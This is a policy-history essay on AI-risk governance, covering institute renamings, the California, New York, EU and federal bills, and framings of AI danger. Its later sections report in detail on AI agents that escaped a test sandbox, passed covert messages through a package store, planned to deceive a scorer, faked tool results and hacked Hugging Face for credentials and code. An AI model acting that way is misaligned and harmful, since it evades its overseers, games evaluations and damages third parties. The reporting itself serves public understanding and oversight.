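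After the renaming, the institute's staff kept studying whether models could deceive their overseers or escape human control, and in the summer of 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. The new name therefore described its work less well than the old one had, at least if "security" means only defence against attackers. Critics such as Gebru and Bender had warned that talk of catastrophe would crowd out concern about discrimination. In this case a government did drop bias, a subject closer to AI ethics, and keep catastrophic risks, although it also removed the word "safety".

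The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and presented this as an end to the regulation and censorship that had been imposed in the name of security. The centre kept the voluntary testing of American models, focusing on "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also took on two jobs that have little to do with safety in any of its usual meanings: examining foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence, and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies. That autumn it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

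| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Kept | Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control | Voluntary tests for weapons and hacking |
| Added | Criminal misuse | Evaluation of rivals' models; opposition to foreign rules |
| Dropped | Bias, freedom of speech | "Safety" as the stated purpose |

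An engineer who tested models for their knowledge of pathogens could have kept much the same job in either country after the renaming. The change mattered more to people outside the institutes. Scientists who wanted to study unfair software lost an official partner in London, and foreign diplomats who had joined a network of "safety" institutes now had an American counterpart instructed to oppose their regulations.

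### Washington, from the 2023 order to "superintelligence"

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its strictest provision applied to companies training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than outside experts thought any existing model had used. These companies had to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, so security was part of the American approach well before any AI institute had the word in its name.

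Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later he told officials to find and undo policies made under it that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In Paris, Vance promised a plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". "America's AI Action Plan", published in July, was mainly meant to speed up AI development and treated it as a race that the United States had to win. It still recommended that the government assess frontier models for threats to national security, and it addressed the control problem by calling for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

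The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, published a statement in September 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could do it safely and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, a level that rivals were bound to pass. The new statement set no date and applied only to a kind of machine that did not yet exist, so a company could go on releasing better models for some time without violating the ban. It is hard, however, to tell when a laboratory has started to build superintelligence.

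A year later, officials in Washington were also using the word "superintelligence." It came up again in September 2026, in connection with a White House accord with AI companies and a dialogue between the United States and China. Trump nevertheless rejected the idea of slowing down. Bostrom had introduced superintelligence to most readers as something people should not build until they knew how to control it. An official who talks about superintelligence while promising to keep up the pace accepts that the potential benefits are large, and perhaps that the dangers are too, but does not accept Bostrom's advice to solve control first.

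The main policy had not changed by late autumn. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported in November 2026 that Trump had signed orders to limit regulation by individual states and had chosen a voluntary arrangement in which American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. This is closer supervision than Biden's in one respect, because under the 2023 order companies mostly reported on tests they had run themselves. But Biden's reporting rule was compulsory, whereas a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. At the end of November, Amodei requested a federal power to halt development, which would have to be compulsory to be of any use.

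### Elections, China or evidence?

Changes of government explain much of the renaming in the United States. Trump and Vance said openly that they were reversing their predecessors' policy, and they did so before any new finding about AI could have persuaded them.

Elections explain the renaming less well elsewhere. Britain's Labour Party took power in July 2024 and kept the name "AI Safety Institute" for seven months. South Korea and France had dropped "safety" from the titles of their summits by May 2024, before either Britain or the United States voted in new leaders. Hosts who want to attract AI companies have their own reasons to prefer a cheerful title. President Emmanuel Macron, for instance, told the Paris summit that he too wanted to cut red tape, but insisted that trust required regulation, according to DW. An election also can't explain why the same administration that had mocked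 talk of safety began to talk about superintelligence in 2026.

Competition with China is a more plausible explanation for the renaming in early 2025. DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model a few weeks before the Paris summit, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. According to DW, Vance warned the delegates that accepting cheap technology from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Lutnick's decision to have the renamed centre examine foreign models fits the same concern.

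Yet the rivalry was already serious in 2023. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and both countries still signed at Bletchley a year later. In Paris, China signed and the United States refused. By 2026 the two governments were preparing to discuss superintelligence with each other. Officials may respond to a rival by hurrying or by negotiating, depending on whether they are more afraid of losing the race or of what both sides might build. Competition with China probably explains why Washington resisted limits on its own companies, but it does little to predict which word officials would choose next.

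Models were getting better at biology and at finding flaws in software, which would justify a sharper focus on weapons and hacking. But ministers at Seoul had already listed weapons among the severe risks, next to models that evade oversight, so the case for that focus existed before the institutes dropped "safety" from their names. And no discovery in early 2025 suggested that biased software had stopped doing harm. Britain's decision to drop bias looks more like a political choice than a response to new evidence. It resembles Vance's demand in Paris that AI stay free of "ideological bias", though Kyle did not give that as his reason.

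Evidence probably played a larger part in 2026. TVW mentions reports of frontier models that broke their instructions during tests and in some cases escaped their test environments and hacked into real companies. Employees and leaders of AI companies were also raising concerns in public. Officials who had called such fears speculative would have found that position harder to defend, and the word "superintelligence" returned around this time. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the change, since the companies' own warnings may have mattered as much. Officials also had not made the inspections compulsory by November, though they would have had a strong reason to do so if they had fully accepted the evidence.

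## What happens to a warning when it is written into law?

The ministers at Seoul agreed that some AI risks were "severe" but put off deciding what that meant. People who draft a law have to decide, because companies will want to know which models it covers, how much harm counts as a catastrophe, what they must do about it and who can sue them. California lawmakers answered these questions twice, in bills by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, which mainly would have required companies to prevent a disaster, in September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed the second, which mainly requires them to publish a plan for preventing one.

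### SB 1047: a duty to prevent catastrophe

Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The number of operations matched the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Computing tends to get cheaper, so the cost condition would have kept the law from reaching small companies later on. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text, which does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its term is "critical harm", which a model had to cause or materially enable:

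- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The item about limited oversight is the control problem in legal form. To apply it, a judge would only have to imagine a person doing what the machine did. The court would not have to decide whether a machine can have a will of its own, the question Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued over in 1960.

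Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy of the plan, and be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

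A California Senate analysis of SB 1047 noted that people in the state are already liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The bill would have let the state's attorney general act earlier, when a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also have claimed damages.

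### The argument over SB 1047

Scott Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises the large companies had already made, according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Hinton, Bengio and Musk also supported it.

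OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers out of California and that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Open-source developers worried more specifically about their responsibility for altered copies of their models. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and alter it. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care that altered copies were safe too, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. Some critics feared that a developer would have to be able to shut down every copy in the world, but the final text required this only for copies the developer controlled. The duty of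 care still covered altered copies, and a cautious company might have met it by no longer publishing weights.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that this would hurt university researchers, who depend on open models. Hardly any university can spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would rarely have applied to academics directly. The harm to them would have come from companies such as Meta sharing less.

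In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Scott Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". His main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

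Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, since a small model trained on data about pathogens could do more harm than an enormous chatbot. But he proposed no better test, and the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on even fewer companies. If the threshold gave false security in 2024, it presumably still did in 2025. His request for evidence had more influence on what followed than his objection to the threshold.

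### SB 53: a duty to disclose

On the day of the veto, Newsom named a panel of experts that included Li, according to the website California Compute. The panel's June 2025 report prioritized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes Scott Wiener's second bill, SB 53, as an attempt to put those recommendations into law. The comparison below draws on the texts of both bills, with the text of SB 53 taken from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

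| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| What counts as catastrophe | Mass casualties or, for some causes, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
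| Before release | Test the model, and don't release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Must be possible | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek up to 30 percent of computing costs, plus damages | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

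Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to fix this or keep the model off the market, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. Under SB 53, the company must follow its own published safety plan. If the plan allows release with extra monitoring, the company may go ahead once it has published a summary of its findings.

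The law penalises a company for breaking its plan or for making false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company sets its own danger thresholds and may change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague plans with few commitments that the company could break.

Requiring disclosure was sensible for legislators who did not know what a safe model looks like. A court applying SB 1047 would have had little basis for deciding what risk was unreasonable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, and argues that it replaces their voluntary commitments with duties and penalties. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from being punished by their employer for reporting serious dangers. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, according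 to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators dropped them.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York made the same change within one law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and rewrite the law to resemble California's. The rewritten law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

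Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, but it requires yearly independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the bill's main distinguishing feature. An auditor can determine whether a company follows its safety plan, but not necessarily whether the plan is good. Another problem is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 both concern the people who do the checking. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors, through which the public could report misconduct.

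The European Union's AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk". This covers serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely from the most capable models. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that Bengio helped to write names four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

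The European approach is closer to prevention, because the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with sales of $20 billion that is $600 million, against California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The definition includes fundamental rights, so it can also cover the concerns of AI ethics researchers, which the American laws on catastrophic risk leave to other legislation. But this breadth makes it harder for a developer to tell what counts.

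### What the definitions leave out

Human extinction would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 because it would kill more than 50 people, but a company has the same duties whether the risk it foresees is extinction or a disaster that kills 51 people. The law also requires a single incident, and the gradual loss of human control that Burden et al. describe might happen without one. The American state laws don't address the race between companies, which the pause letter described as the cause of the danger, or whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

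These omissions are arguably a gain. Legislators can vote for such a law without believing in a machine takeover, and California's senators passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute. Judges can count casualties more easily than they can assess humanity's prospects. Incident reports might also supply the evidence that believers and sceptics both lack. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, a failure that kills 60 people should come before one that kills everyone, so a low threshold gives society time to react.

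The last argument depends on the threshold for reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). This looks like the kind of early warning the law should catch. But SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without such harm, the state would have to show that the models deceived their developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models did try to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so a lawyer could argue that the incident qualified.

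### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas returned to the original fear in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence, and would halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

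The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had trouble defining superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of domains. A prosecutor might have argued that this covered models already on sale. The later announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the definition to systems that exceed people in most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, which an inspector could hardly test safely. Other legislators rely on computing power because officials can measure it before training begins, even though it is a poor indicator of danger.

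Sanders had used the industry's own warnings before. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the findings of his March 2026 bill to halt data centre construction quote Musk's remark that AI is akin to "summoning the demon" and Amodei's forecast about lost office jobs. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind went further than their employers and endorsed the superintelligence ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which also described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when a new Congress begins in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

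### The dispute over overriding state law

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which American lawyers call *preemption*. The technology industry has sought preemption because it would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument does not apply well to SB 53, whose main duties fall on a handful of very large businesses. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

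The first attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

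The dispute does not follow party lines. In February 2026 the White House called a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, "unfixable", though it would have imposed duties similar to those in SB 53. The bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against a draft federal bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

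Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had written that draft. In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which offered more in exchange for preemption. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. In return, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. None of the three state laws gives officials this power. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual judgment to ask of an auditor, who might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

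In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her new outline proposes "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She also wants disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better AI systems with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Federal law would then require companies to report the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

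## Which ways of describing the danger keep returning?

Under California's SB 53, companies report dangerous incidents much as airlines report near misses, while the Sanders bill describes superintelligence as a possible new master. Both ways of describing the danger are much older than the legislation. Eight frames have returned often since 1863, though the number depends on how finely one divides them. Anthis and colleagues note that Gilardi and colleagues found four narratives enough to describe recent AI news.

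Some people describe AI as a servant that obeys too literally. Norbert Wiener did so in 1960. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, did so after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company in July 2026. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Others describe AI as a successor species. Butler did so, probably as a joke, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written seriously of an AI that may be "smart enough to develop its own successor".

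Warnings about AI have repeatedly described the danger as an arms race, an accident or a deliberate attack. Vinge had an arms race in mind when he argued in 1993 that a national ban would fail. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the United States and China spy on each other and build up weapons, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed accidents in 2016. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked companies to log incidents and let independent researchers look for root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Bill Joy feared small groups of attackers, and OpenAI predicted in its August 2026 incident report that attackers will deliberately use groups of AI agents.

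Buolamwini and Gebru documented injustice that people were already facing, and Bender was still urging attention to such injustice in May 2026. Samuel objected to inflated claims when he denied that a machine is a genie. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a user of the social network Bluesky who called the news about OpenAI's agents "basically a marketing pitch". Brown and Duguid saw the technology as ordinary, something society adopts slowly and can refuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have since set out that view most fully.

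| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy | Early statement | Recent statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal servant | The machine does what people said, not what they meant | Badly specified goals | Careless | Better goals, a way to interrupt | Wiener, 1960 | Woodward, 2026 |
| Successor species | Machines displace people | Machines that build better machines | A reckless gamble | Stop, or solve control first | Butler, 1863 | Clark |
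| Arms race | Everyone builds faster than is safe | Rivalry between firms or states | Collective folly, or a contest the right side must win | Shared limits, or speed | Vinge, 1993 | *AI 2027*, 2025 |
| Industrial accident | Complex systems fail in unplanned ways | Poor design and monitoring | Negligence, seldom malice | Incident reports, investigations | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | METR, 2026 |
| Security threat | Attackers gain powerful tools | Hostile people, weak defences | Attackers are guilty, defenders lax | Stronger defences, restricted access | Joy, 2000 | OpenAI, 2026 |
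| Injustice now | AI hurts people with little power | Companies and agencies that escape blame | Unfair | Rights, liability, a say for those affected | Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018 | Bender, 2026 |
| Inflated claims | People believe too much about AI | Marketing, credulous reporting | Dishonest or gullible | Scepticism, evidence | Samuel, 1960 | Bluesky user, 2026 |
| Ordinary technology | Society adapts badly to a powerful tool | Slow or weak institutions | Alarm misdirects effort | Resilience, rules for particular uses | Brown and Duguid, 2000 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 |

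### AI as ordinary technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this takes neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps by which AI changes society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and eventually whole organisations and laws adapt. A better model directly speeds up only the first step. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and the benefit took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity figures. An August 2024 study found that 40 percent of American adults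 used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Progress is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help in practice.

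Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI system could not overcome such limits by redesigning itself, because the limits lie outside it. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish. Against catastrophic risks they mainly recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and adapt. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

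They clarified the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) and conceded some points. They said they should have made it clearer that resilience also applies to diffuse harms, such as those of chatbots that flatter unstable users. They had dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but now thought it had a real basis, because new abilities reach everyone at once and people must keep deciding whether to use them. In a footnote they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In a February 2026 paper, they and other co-authors proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

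Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks self-improvement is the central question and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely mentions it. He also argues that evolution never optimised people for tasks such as forecasting, so machines could far surpass us at them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes our tools, which AI will also improve. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, objects that Narayanan foresees CEOs leaving most big decisions to AI, which sounds close to artificial general intelligence. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not make it wrong.

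The evidence about adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast well. It supports their view of danger less strongly, because an attack or an escape needs only one reckless user, however slowly everyone else adopts the technology. They say their arguments about economics and safety are largely separate. On safety, they claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

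### Nuclear weapons, pandemics, aviation and climate change

People who compare AI to *nuclear weapons* usually want governments to control it through treaties and inspections. The comparison works best for computing hardware, because training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which inspectors can look for just as they look for the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. It works badly for the finished model, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in being a commercial product that private companies sell to millions of customers who find it useful at work.

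The *pandemic* comparison draws attention to things that copy themselves, and to the need to act while their numbers are still small. But a virus has no customers, investors or designers. Companies build AI on purpose and could stop, so a comparison with a natural disease can hide their responsibility.

*Aviation* provides a model of compulsory investigation after every crash. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, METR's report on the 2026 break-in, demanded "NTSB-level access", referring to the US board that investigates air accidents. Airlines became safe by learning from many crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. That method fails if the first serious AI accident is too severe to recover from. Unlike an aeroplane, an AI agent may also tamper with the record of what it did.

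Writers who invoke *climate change* tend to expect harm that builds up while a powerful industry resists. Birchtree's *AI as Normal Technology* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who suspects that AI's story will look similar, with harmful incidents already happening. Platformer goes further and likens people who dismissed the break-in to climate deniers. But calling someone an AI "denialist" assumes a scientific consensus. Climate scientists can measure the warming and agree on its main cause, while AI researchers have no comparable agreement about a machine takeover.

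### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online library where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into it during tests called ExploitGym, in which a model receives a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained for persistence and teamwork. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent, or copy of a model, ran in isolation without direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory.

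Agents had been misusing this store for two months. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried to break through Artifactory to get them. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, so the store became a place where agents exchanged messages. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed part of this activity.

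On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

The next day agents began leaving messages again, this time in the names of folders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many of them had impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

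Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they predicted in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer they expected. One agent assigned work, and others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

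On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information. Other agents copied the trick, ran commands on the servers and, in under 13 hours, gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part, and they downloaded four private collections of code. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

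Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored until 20 July, after a separate alarm. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The known losses were small. Hugging Face reported stolen credentials and access to some internal data, but found no sign of changes to its public models.

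The two reports give different accounts of the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers to their tests. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, since many already treated their tasks as impossible. Their evidence is unusually direct, because they had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and worked within dates that OpenAI had set. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though they say it acknowledged any omission important to their conclusions.

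### Eight descriptions of the same events

Woodward's remark about a machine that did as it was asked fits much of what happened. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could hack, but the agents pursued the score, as training had encouraged them to do. One agent, told to give a post on a test website a particular time, had no button for doing so. It took control of the computer, changed the time, and received its reward. But Woodward's remark leaves out that, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay".

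People who fear AI as a successor species are alarmed by the agents' teamwork and self-sacrifice in the Hugging Face attack. Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, collected headlines that included "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation". One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The headlines omit how narrow the agents' aim was. In every case of tampering that the investigators examined, the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, not people, and by 13 July they had found no general way to do so.

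Neither report mentions an arms race as a cause. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking the compromised store offline, which looks hasty, but its account doesn't link the restart to competition. Blaming a rivalry between countries also seems odd given the experience of the victim, Hugging Face, which could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, Platformer reported.

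The missed alarms are the best evidence for describing the breach as an industrial accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on them. Stephen Casper of Harvard inferred from a separate OpenAI post that the company had not been monitoring whole sequences of actions, which he considers basic. But the comparison is limited, because a faulty valve does not search for a way to open itself. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, a problem that investigators of ordinary accidents rarely face.

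Security specialists often blame poor engineering and weak defences. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar. Werd I/O's *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* faults OpenAI for failing to isolate its models and Hugging Face for letting them in. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that the agents also reached credentials for four accounts on other services, and quotes a Georgetown researcher as saying that "the front door was left open" in several of these cases.

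Much of this is persuasive, since agents had reached the internet in May and OpenAI kept running them. But some of the flaws in Artifactory were previously unknown, and a commentary quoted in *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) points out that Hugging Face is hard to defend because its business is to run other people's models and code. The weak security that let the agents out also doesn't explain why they tried to get out.

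The injustice frame usually concerns people with little power. Its argument about responsibility still applies here, although the direct victim was a technology company. In a widely shared LinkedIn post quoted by The National (2026), one user wrote that they had expected somebody to go to prison and complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of "what OpenAI just did". But someone who looks only for the responsible managers will miss what the transcripts show about how training shaped the agents.

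Other sceptics suspected a publicity stunt. They could point to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, which reported that OpenAI had explicitly told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation", so some hacking was to be expected. But a staged event is very unlikely, because Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI knew its own models were involved. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, considers the milder charge that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power. He doubts that any such gain would outweigh the risk of an uncontrollable model that might attack other companies.

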